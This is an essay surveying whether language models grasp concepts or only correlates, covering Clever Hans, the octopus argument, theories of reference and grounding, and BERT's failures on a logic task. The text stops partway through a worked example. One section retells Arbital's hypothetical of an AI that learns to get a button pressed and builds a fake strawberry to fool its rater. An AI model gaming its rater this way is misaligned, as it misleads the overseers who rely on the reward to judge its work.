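# Whether AI models learn concepts or only the statistics that accompany them

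## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Companies train these models on enormous quantities of writing by people who use concepts. Somebody who knows what a strawberry is writes a sentence about strawberries, and only the sentence goes into the training data. Researchers disagree about whether a model that learns the patterns in such sentences also gains the knowledge behind them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes one camp that credits the models with human-like capacities and another that sees shallow pattern matching, sometimes in the same system.

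Sceptics hold that a model learns correlates, which are features that usually accompany a concept or a right answer without making the answer right. Redness, for example, is a correlate of being a strawberry. It is a decent way to identify strawberries in a fruit shop but a poor one in a toy shop, where many other things are red.

Sceptics can accept that AI models give right answers and still question how the models reach them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. (A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate text, its "chain of thought", before it answers.) Nobody in the article denies that such models produce significant and accurate results, but Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that they may be "right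 for the wrong reasons". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

### The finger and the moon

Buddhists have an old image for mistaking a sign for the thing it indicates. In the Śūraṅgama Sūtra, the Buddha tells his attendant Ānanda that he is listening to the teaching in the wrong way, and compares him to a man being shown the moon by someone pointing at it. The man, "guided by the pointing finger", should look at the moon. If he takes the finger for the moon, he fails to see the moon, and "he is mistaken, too, about the finger" (quoted in English in Bermant, 2018, *Finger, Text, and Moon*).

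A man who mistakes a pointing finger for the moon also misunderstands the finger. He may describe its length and nail accurately and still miss that it is there to point at something else. If text is the finger and its subject is the moon, the analogy expresses a strong form of the sceptic's claim. A system that has learned only which words occur together lacks the concepts, and its account of the words is incomplete too. The mistake also spoils the distinctions that depend on it. In *Discourse 027 Summary*, a modern teacher's commentary on the sutra, Lu translates a further line in which the man can no longer tell light from dark, because he has taken the finger's form for the moon's brightness.

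But the finger also points somewhere, and in both translations the man ought to follow it. Bermant comments that the guidance and the truth are different but have an important connection. The Buddha himself makes the point in words, and he expects his listener, Ānanda, to benefit from them. Ānanda has eyes, which a language model may lack, so he can turn from the finger to the sky. A model that learns from text alone has only fingers, but it has many of them, pointing from different places, and several lines of sight can fix a position that a single line leaves open. The image doesn't settle whether that is enough for having the concept.

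People have also used the image of a finger pointing to the moon to draw the opposite conclusion. In *Conversation with Shoukei Matsumoto* (2025), Matsumoto, a Japanese Buddhist priest, remarks that a language model words a translation a little differently each time while the meaning feels the same. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, answers that the vector is the same and that the wordings are different fingers pointing to one moon. A vector here is the list of numbers by which the model encodes a piece of text. On this reading, the model already has the meaning, and human readers miss it when they cling to an exact wording.

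### The strawberry and the button

Machine learning has its own version of the problem, which shows more precisely what goes wrong. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes hypothetical developers who want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. They use examples to teach it what a strawberry is. User1 places objects on the pedestal, and User2 watches and presses a button after seeing a strawberry there. Each press marks an example as positive.

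Between the fruit and the label runs a chain of causes:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → it sits on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges it to be a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The developers intend the label to mean "strawberry", but the AI receives it as a button press. Several concepts along the chain from farm to button press would sort the examples well: things that come from strawberry farms, strawberries, things User2 takes for strawberries, and whatever gets the button pressed.

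"Whatever gets the button pressed" fits the labels at least as well as any other rule, because the label is the button press itself. If User2 errs on three of 1,000 examples, the "strawberry" rule agrees with 997 labels and the button rule with all 1,000. If User2 never errs, the two rules tie, and nothing in the labels favours the strawberry rule. In Arbital's example of an error, User2 slips on a banana peel in the control room and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The strawberry rule can't account for that label, but the button rule can, because the slip caused a press.

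More examples do not help, because User2 labels them with the same button. Experiments may make things worse. If the AI builds a plastic strawberry good enough to fool User2 and puts it on the pedestal to find out whether it counts, User2 presses the button, and the result supports the wrong hypothesis. Giving a third person an override button would only add another step to the causal chain.

Arbital states that the argument applies only if the system is capable enough to model the later links. A simple image classifier with no model of User2 cannot learn a rule about User2's psychology. It might instead learn "red and roughly conical", which is a different failure. Arbital also discusses ways to block the unwanted rule, such as forbidding the learned relation from passing through the system's model of User2, but doubts that such a ban would hold against a very capable system.

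The Arbital entry also makes a point for the other side of the debate. Strawberries are the usual reason why User2 presses the button, so a system that predicts the presses well has to take strawberries into account. A concept late in the chain implicitly includes the earlier links. The system might therefore have a good concept of a strawberry and use it to help predict the button presses, in which case its aim would be wrong but its concept would be fine. The wrong aim is the whole problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, but the case somewhat supports the view that the system has the concept.

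### How next-word training works

Text stands at the end of a chain too. The moon shines, somebody sees it, forms a thought and writes a sentence, and only the sentence reaches the model. In place of a button press, the training signal is the next word. Five sentences are enough to show the principle:

- The moon is bright.
- The moon is round.
- The moon is bright tonight.
- The lamp is bright.
- The coin is round.

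Anyone with a pencil can make a small language model out of these by counting. The word "is" occurs five times. "Bright" follows it three times and "round" twice, so after "is" the model gives "bright" a probability of 3/5 and "round" 2/5. A longer look back sharpens the prediction. "Moon is" occurs three times, with "bright" next in two of them:

P(bright | moon is) = count(moon is bright) / count(moon is) = 2/3

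The only word recorded after "coin is" is "round". Counts like these describe the distribution of the words, meaning how often each form occurs and which other forms occur near it.

The counting model has no entry for "sun", so when it is given the new beginning "The sun is", it falls back on the counts for "is" and outputs "bright", which is correct. It also outputs "bright" after "The cave is". Both outputs come from the same counts, without using any facts about suns or caves. A test with questions only about suns would still give the model a perfect score.

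A real language model keeps no such table. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a vector. Layer by layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with information from the tokens around it. Millière and Buckner give the example of "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model has to connect "it" with "class". At the end the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next, given all the tokens so far:

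P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Training compares this output with the token that came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next word is "bright" and the model gave it 0.6, the penalty is about 0.51; if the model gave it 0.1, the penalty is about 2.30. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. Almost every long sequence of words is new, so a table of whole sequences would be useless. The network has to treat different contexts as alike in some respects, and the open question is which ones.

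Developers call this stage pretraining. They then train the model on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, and they teach reasoning models to write a chain of thought.

The training objective constrains what a model can learn, but it doesn't completely describe what the model ends up doing. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding, from the fact that a model was trained to predict words, that predicting words is all it does. That conclusion also leaves out the training that comes after word prediction. Mathematicians can prove some limits on a model from its architecture alone. But a low penalty is compatible with a rule, a collection of correlates, or some mixture of the two, so finding out which one a given model has learned requires examining it after training.

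### A right answer from the wrong source

The standard example of a correlate producing right answers is Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who tapped out sums, dates and the spelling of words with a hoof. A commission including the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no deliberate trickery and none of the familiar unconscious cues. Hans's owner, von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to calculate.

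Pfungst's *Clever Hans* reports the experiments that explained the horse's apparent ability to read numerals and add. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew which numeral was on the card, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew. To test addition, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

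To find out how Hans was getting the answers, Pfungst then put large blinders on him. With the questioner out of view, 2 of 35 answers were correct. With the blinders still on but the questioner visible, 89% of 56 were correct, so Hans's dislike of the blinders could not explain the failures. The cue was the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and when the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly without noticing. Once he knew this, Pfungst could get any answer he liked. When he asked for three plus four and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen. Later accounts sometimes get the cue wrong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning research, says Hans read facial expressions, but Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back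 on the horse and still give the signal.

Hans was very good at detecting small movements, and he reacted in about a third of a second to ones that most spectators could not see. In September 1904, a Frankfurt newspaper quoted by Pfungst had already guessed that the horse had learned "something quite different" from what his teacher intended. His case has the same structure as the strawberry and the button. Hans got bread or carrots for right answers, and he could earn them as reliably by stopping when the questioner's head jerked as by doing arithmetic. Ordinary demonstrations could not have exposed the difference, because the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view. Pfungst had to construct cases in which the questioner's posture did not indicate the right answer.

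Machine-learning researchers use the horse's name for the same effect in their own systems. They also call it a shortcut when a system answers by relying on a correlate of the concept and fails when the two no longer occur together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Its accuracy score did not reveal that it relied on the tag. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) cites image models that sort everyday objects as well as people do, but whose accuracy collapses when someone alters the pictures in ways people cannot see.

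Language models may have this problem even though pretraining uses no human labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) finds the effect widespread in models that learn without labels, and traces it mainly to built-in tendencies of the learning method, which remain no matter how much data is used.

### Four things people mean by "understanding"

Pfungst wrote that a memory of a particular horse keeps the accidental features of the occasion, whereas the concept "horse" contains only the essential characteristics. This suggests a working standard for both animals and machines: having a concept means being able to sort, infer and act by what makes something an instance of it, including in unfamiliar cases. Many people mean something else by "understanding", however, and much of the disagreement over language models comes from confusing four different things.

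Some people who ask whether a model has concepts want to know whether its words refer to the world, for example whether "moon" stands for the moon when a model outputs it. This requires grounding, a connection between a symbol and its object that does not run only through other symbols, as dictionary definitions do. Bender and Koller deny that text alone can supply this connection, and illustrate the point with an octopus that eavesdrops on human messages. Some philosophers hold that a word refers through the history of its use, in which case a model may inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts five standard positions, which differ partly over whether meaning is referential or inferential, where a word's inferential meaning depends on which conclusions it supports. Experiments can check whether a model meets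 the conditions set by a given theory of reference, but they cannot choose between the theories. Two people who agree on every fact about the model may therefore still disagree about whether its words refer.

Correct use in new cases is the sense of learning a concept that tests can measure most directly. Like Pfungst, the examiner writes questions that have one answer if the model uses the concept and another if it relies on the concept's usual correlates. Such questions often involve a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model trained on and those in the test. A model may pass because the questions, or close variants of them, were in its training text. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as a confusing format. Pfungst guarded against this kind of failure by alternating trials with and without a questioner who knew the answer, because a tired or sulky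 horse would have failed at both.

Others mean that the model has something inside it that corresponds to the subject and produces the answers. Behaviour cannot fully establish this. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up each remark in a gigantic database of all possible exchanges. It would use words faultlessly, but only by lookup. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally like this, because they produce text that was absent from their training data and can memorise only so much. But many possible mechanisms lie between a lookup table and a general rule. Researchers can partly test what is inside a network with probes, which read information from its internal activity, and interventions, which change that activity to see whether the answers change too. Deciding whether an internal state counts as *mistaken* about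 the world, or merely has an unusual cause, also requires a theory of what the state is for.

In the Quanta article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and Kambhampati disagree mainly about how AI models work. Bubeck thinks it more productive to discuss what the models can do, and the two differ little on that. But he also maintains that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, which is a claim about its process. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is a competing account of that process. A correct proof is evidence of what a model can do, but it leaves much uncertain about how the model produced it.

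Finally, some people mean conscious experience, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be the system. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, while philosophers and cognitive scientists increasingly agree that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of them think consciousness requires a living body. Others think a machine could be conscious, but that today's models lack features the leading theories require, such as certain feedback loops. A model's own reports can't settle the question, because its training text is full of people describing their experiences and it would produce similar descriptions either way. Researchers can check a model's design against the features a theory requires, but the result is only as reliable as the theory. Even if a model applied a concept correctly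 in every new case anyone devised, that would not make it any clearer whether the model experienced anything.

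## The view that text alone cannot supply meaning

Most recent versions of this view start from an argument that appeared two years before ChatGPT. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate the form of language from its meaning. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.) Form is whatever anyone can observe of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between forms and what people use them to get across:

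M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. The intents are about things outside language, so somebody who says "Open the window!" wants an actual window opened.

Conventional meaning sits between the two. It is the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across all its uses. A speaker picks words whose conventional meaning suits the purpose, and the listener works out the rest from the situation. Bender and Koller borrow the example of a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon". A dictionary is little help here, because the listener has to know how Napoleon stood in his portraits and guess what the photographer wants.

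The argument is that training text contains only expressions, so a learner sees one side of the relation and cannot find out what the expressions are paired with. More text only adds more expressions. Similarly, someone with a complete list of the surnames in a town, but no addresses, could study it for years without learning who lives where. The comparison is fair only if the list carries no information about the addresses. If neighbours had signed up together, the order of the names would reveal a good deal about who lives near whom, and much of the later dispute is about how much information about the world text carries in this way.

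### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands, where they find telegraphs joined by an underwater cable and begin to chat. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O can't see the islands and starts with no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it predicts B's replies very accurately and notices which words appear in similar contexts, but it still could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

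Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk, which needs little more than coherence. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, but it has seen "nail" and "mango" in similar positions. B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but in Bender and Koller's view she has supplied all the meaning herself.

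Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon from them. A useful answer has to connect the words with real sticks and a real bear, which O cannot do. O would fail the test here, but the bear kills A before she notices the deception. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same emergency.

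The story contains a prediction about behaviour and a claim about meaning. The prediction, that a learner with access only to form will eventually be found out, has held up poorly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models already often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch.

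Bender and Koller expected their octopus, O, to fail because people keep having new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But instead of memorising pairs, a learner could extract general regularities about ropes and sticks from what people write and apply them to a message it had never seen. To do this, it would have to favour some hypotheses over others. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, has students explain why an octopus with no preference for simple theories would face a practically infinite number of theories about what the two humans were discussing.

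Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired translations. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as ones that learn from pairs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that accurate translation may not require understanding, which would let them keep their conclusion. A critic can say the same about any task a model masters, and the disagreement is then about what "understanding" means.

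The catapult answers do not refute the claim about meaning, which concerns what O's replies mean when they come from O, however good they are. But the claim applies only to language models as Bender and Koller define them, which are systems trained only to predict strings. They imagine training one on all the Java code on GitHub and then asking it to run a program, or training one on English text and unrelated photos and then asking how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call these tests ridiculous, and intend them to be, because the training data lack what the model would need. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text linked to photos, from records of successful interaction, or from examples labelled by people. Developers now train models on images as well as text, reward them for good answers and connect them to tools that run code. The argument as Bender and Koller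 stated it therefore covers pretraining on text, but not everything developers do to a current model.

Proponents of this view also appeal to how children learn. Infants in an English-speaking environment picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not from Mandarin television. Toddlers learned a new label from an adult who was attending to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings are good reasons to think that children need other people, but weaker evidence that a learner needs contact with objects, because television also shows objects while the words are being spoken.

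### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

In his 1980 Chinese room argument, John Searle grants that the machine can perform well, whereas Bender and Koller expect a system built from form alone to fail a sensitive enough test. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following rules for using a library of Chinese books. The answers are good, so the room seems to outsiders to understand Chinese, but the person inside doesn't, and Searle thinks nothing else in the room does either. The usual reply is that the person is only a component, and a component's ignorance proves little about the whole, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain knows Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Searle never explains what understanding is.

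Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, is whether a machine's symbols can mean anything apart from what human readers make of them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, with no other language to start from, out of a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains unknown shapes with more unknown shapes, and looking those up only leads to others. Harnad was attacking programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks could solve the problem by linking the basic symbols to sensory representations of things. Language models are neural networks, but they get their vectors from text, so they seem to face the same problem with vectors in place of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They also doubt Harnad's solution, because a link between a word and a stored image connects one internal representation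 to another without explaining how the image comes to be about the thing.

### What perfect answers about code could teach

The text of a program carries evidence about what the program does, because programmers write unit tests, which are short checks such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, and they mostly write ones that pass. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use such tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could gain from this kind of evidence in the best case.

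Their learner can put questions to an "assertion oracle", an imaginary source that never errs. The learner names two expressions, e and e′, and a context κ, which is the text around them. The oracle returns

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

After asking the oracle finitely many questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then uses two of these representations to decide whether the expressions are equal in a given context. If it is right in every case, the learner has "emulated" the meaning of the language. This standard is modest, because the learner has to capture that 2+6 and 5+3 are equal but needn't connect either of them with eight apples. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists in picking out objects in the world, an ungrounded system lacks it.

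In a *strongly transparent* language, an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is like this, because 2+6 equals 8 whether it stands alone or comes before +4. Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can emulate every such language. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, checking whether each one equals the target expression. It stops at the first match and records that string's position in the order. For both 2+6 and 5+3 it stops at 8, so the two get the same number. The search always ends, because the list includes the target itself.

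Variables break this method. After `x = 2`, the expression x+6 is worth 8, and after `x = 5` it is worth 11, so no single place in the order will do. That need not be fatal, since the learner might record a rule for how the value depends on the context. But Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which no finite number of questions is enough to find the rule. Every program in the family defines a function, `leq()`, which checks whether a number n written in the program is smaller than M. Within one language M always has the same value, but no program states it, and it may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks whether `leq()` equals True when n is 1, 10 and 1,000, and gets a yes each time:

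| n | `leq()` if M is 1,001 | `leq()` if M is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True |
| 10 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 1,001 | False | True |

The first three rows are the same for both languages, so the learner builds the same representation for both, and that representation will be wrong about n = 1,001 in one of them. Asking about larger numbers doesn't solve the problem, because two languages could first differ at a number larger still. Anyone who knew M could easily run all the programs, and Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key.

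Real training is harder than this set-up in some ways. The model cannot choose its queries, and its corpus contains errors and mixes the beliefs of many authors. Merrill and colleagues show that if two expressions count as equal whenever at least one author would accept them as equal, even unlimited answers may not settle which expressions really are. Their formal languages also leave out words like "that", whose reference can depend on what the speaker is looking at.

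In other ways the standard is far too strict, because a single mistake in any of infinitely many contexts counts as failure. No person meets that standard either. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs to know about M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for n up to a million. A human programmer who could ask only the same questions would also never find out whether M was infinite. So the theorem refutes the idea that enough assertions must always reveal a language's meaning, but it gives little reason to expect a model to have trouble with ordinary sentences. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result likely holds there.

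### Whether an output needs an intention behind it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a chatbot's outputs are, strictly speaking, meaningless, even if they are useful. They reason that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has the right kind of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have.

The argument for the first premise uses the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had an interpretation that made the sentence true. They then extend the argument to words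 that aren't ambiguous in this way. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could use the same ones. Something has to tie a speaker to one set of conventions, as when "boot" means part of a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. They think only the speaker's attitudes can do this.

One objection is that this asks too much, since a small child says meaningful things without thinking about conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in one of these concepts, rather than the other, leading her to speak.

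This answer makes the second premise partly a question about mechanism, and some of their support for it is shaky. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. That is true of the initial vector, but attention then changes it according to context, so "bat" has a different vector in a conversation about flying mammals than in a cricket report. They also object that the same architecture can process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and cannot detect that its input is language. But neurons also pass on electrical pulses whether the source is an eye or an ear. Their argument that a model trained to predict tokens could at most intend to predict tokens comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

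Even if a model has distinct internal states for the two kinds of bat, they would still ask the harder question of what makes one of those states about an animal. Without an answer, they say, readers merely give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. This pretence is often useful because it leads people to true beliefs.

### Borrowing a word from other people

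One answer is that a word can refer to something even if its user knows almost nothing about it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants happen to trace it in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved the result. Luke knows of Peano only from one mistaken sentence he read. His beliefs fit Gödel, but his word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. In the same way, someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to beeches with "beech".

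If this is right, it doesn't matter that a model has never met Peano or seen a beech. The words in its training text have a history of use, and that history may be enough for the model's own words to refer. The question is then whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled. To make it seem less strange that a model could belong, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to chat normally, most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano.

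Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that to borrow a word's reference, a speaker must also intend to use the word as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who remarked that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some intention of this kind may be necessary, but they think it must require very little if children have it, and they leave open whether models do.

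Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether text can have meaning when the machine producing it has no intentions. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a malfunctioning photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They argue that a new sentence can also inherit meaning from existing text if the process producing it is sensitive to what makes that text intelligible. New names are harder to explain this way, because when a model invents a name for something it has just created, there is no earlier use to inherit from. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that this behaviour would make sense if models had intentions. Some philosophers hold that a system has intentions whenever those intentions explain its behaviour well, whether or not it is conscious.

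Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models are sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but has wildly different meanings. A model trained on its text would presumably end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen's view can accept this and still say that the two models' words refer to different things because their histories differ. But on that view, reference requires very little. Luke can refer to Peano without being able to state one true fact about him, so a model could pass this test of meaning and still be unable to use the concept to sort things or draw inferences.

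### Internal states with a job to do

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for meaning inside the model, and they require more than a borrowed history. On their account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and if evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information was useful. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, because it doesn't have the function of indicating fire. Some neurons in the visual system do have the function of detecting edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

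Text meets the first condition indirectly, because its writers perceive and act in the world. To argue that models can meet the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that follows pretraining. If developers reward accurate answers, this training preserves the internal states that helped the model answer accurately, and accuracy depends on the world. They add, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

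Arbital's example of the strawberry and the button shows how this could go wrong. When the reward comes from a human rater, the model may retain whatever helps it predict the rater's approval, and raters approve of some falsehoods. A reward that depends on whether a program runs, or whether a robot picks up the cup, is harder to get by matching someone's opinion. In a post after their final version came out in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot models trained on a combination of images, language and movement. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help bring about a result in the world.

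In their view, images or a body are not enough by themselves. They imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. The network's words would be richly connected to sights and movements. But it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, as a text model does. Its states would not represent anything beyond patterns in the recordings unless it had the right history of selection.

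Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the grounding that matters here is the link between a representation and the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objects that the account covers too much, since a simple machine feedback controller also has internal states that somebody selected because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, since they say explicitly that a system may have states with content and still lack a mind or any understanding of language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) challenges them on this point, arguing that if grounding is no evidence of understanding, it is unclear what a model gains by having it.

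### Understanding as something felt

Some people think understanding has to be felt, so no account of reference or function would be enough for them. In his 2026 essay *The Lost Subject*, the writer Charles Eisenstein says that understanding "includes an internal, subjective experience". His example is the "aha moment", with its involuntary gasp and the wish to share the discovery. If a machine produces a proof that no human reads, he asks, to whom has it been proved? He accepts that a therapy chatbot may produce insights that no therapist has had, but he thinks it only simulates understanding, because it feels nothing when the patient speaks.

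Performance tests cannot refute this view, because they measure only answers, not the experience that accompanies them. If a therapist and a chatbot gave a patient identical replies, Eisenstein would credit only the therapist with understanding. He already accepts that AI performs in ways that normally come from understanding, so a higher score would not count against his view. Low scores would not support it either, since a confused student may have vivid experiences while getting every answer wrong.

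Eisenstein makes one testable prediction. If feeling is a source of new information, he writes, AI should show "telltale limitations", and conversations with even the best chatbots will sooner or later feel empty. Researchers could test this by having people correspond for a year with either a human or a machine, without telling them which, and seeing whether those writing to machines lose interest first. Eisenstein mentions several studies in which AI therapy relieved symptoms as well as human therapy did, but he thinks they were too short to show the decline he expects. If the decline never came, his prediction would be wrong, but that would not refute his definition of understanding. He bases his claim that models feel nothing largely on how they produce their words, which he describes as "just reinforcement learning and computation". Anyone who thinks a computation could be conscious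 will want a further reason to accept that claim.

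## The view that models learn what accompanies right answers, not the rule

Someone can reject the octopus argument, accept that text carries plenty of information about the world, and still doubt that language models extract it. If a network can get a very low training penalty by using patterns that accompany right answers, it may learn those patterns and never learn the rule. This is a claim about what training usually produces, so experiments can test it more directly than they can test claims about meaning. The most informative experiments use tasks small enough that researchers can write down the complete correct rule and check whether a network follows it.

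### A logic task with a known solution

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built a task of this kind called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts about Alice, such as that she is smart, and some rules, such as that if she is smart and cautious, she is sad. The model has to output whether a query follows from them. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't matter, because the rules connect them at random. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. No problem needs more than six steps of deduction.

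A procedure called forward chaining solves all of these problems. It starts with the facts, finds every rule whose conditions are all among them, adds those rules' conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose the facts are B and C, and the rules are "if A and B, then D", "if B, then E" and "if B and C, then F". The first round adds E and F. The procedure never adds D, because A is not a fact and no rule concludes it.

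Zhang and colleagues worked with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Before training it, they proved that a network of this design could carry out forward chaining by setting its weights by hand. The first layer puts the text into a convenient format, and the later layers each perform one round of the procedure. A network with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem that needs up to n − 2 steps. The standard BERT has 12 layers, enough for ten steps, and the version with hand-set weights got every problem right. So if a trained BERT fails on problems with six steps, it isn't because the network is too small to hold the solution.

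They then trained ordinary BERT models on random problems generated in two ways. In the rule-first method, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answer. In the answer-first method, they decided at random which adjectives were true of Alice and then picked facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce any problem in the task, and forward chaining solves them all, so a model that had learned it would do equally well on both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps a problem needs.

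| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Each model did very well on problems from its own source and much worse on problems from the other, even though either source could have produced any problem in the other. Training on a mixture of the two didn't solve this. The model trained on the mixture got 95.6% of six-step problems from that mixture right. Its accuracy fell to 55.2%, where random guessing would get 50%, after the researchers adjusted the answer-first method to give problems more alternative proofs.

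Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The evidence for this is strong for long deductions but a little weaker for short ones, since the rule-first model scored above 99% on both sources for up to two steps and may have learned something close to the rule for those. The answer-first model, however, scored only 66.9% on rule-first problems that needed a single step. The 2023 conference version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* reports similar failures in T5, another language model from Google.

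### Counting rules instead of following them

One cue BERT had learned was the number of rules. In the rule-first data, the answer is "yes" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. This correlation comes from the kind of logic used, not from careless data collection. An extra rule can create a proof but never destroy one, so problems with more rules tend to have more "yes" answers unless someone deliberately balances them.

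A miniature example of the author's own, which is not part of the study, shows how far counting can get. The only fact is A, and the question is whether C follows. The rules come from the six one-step rules that connect A, B and C:

A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A, C→B

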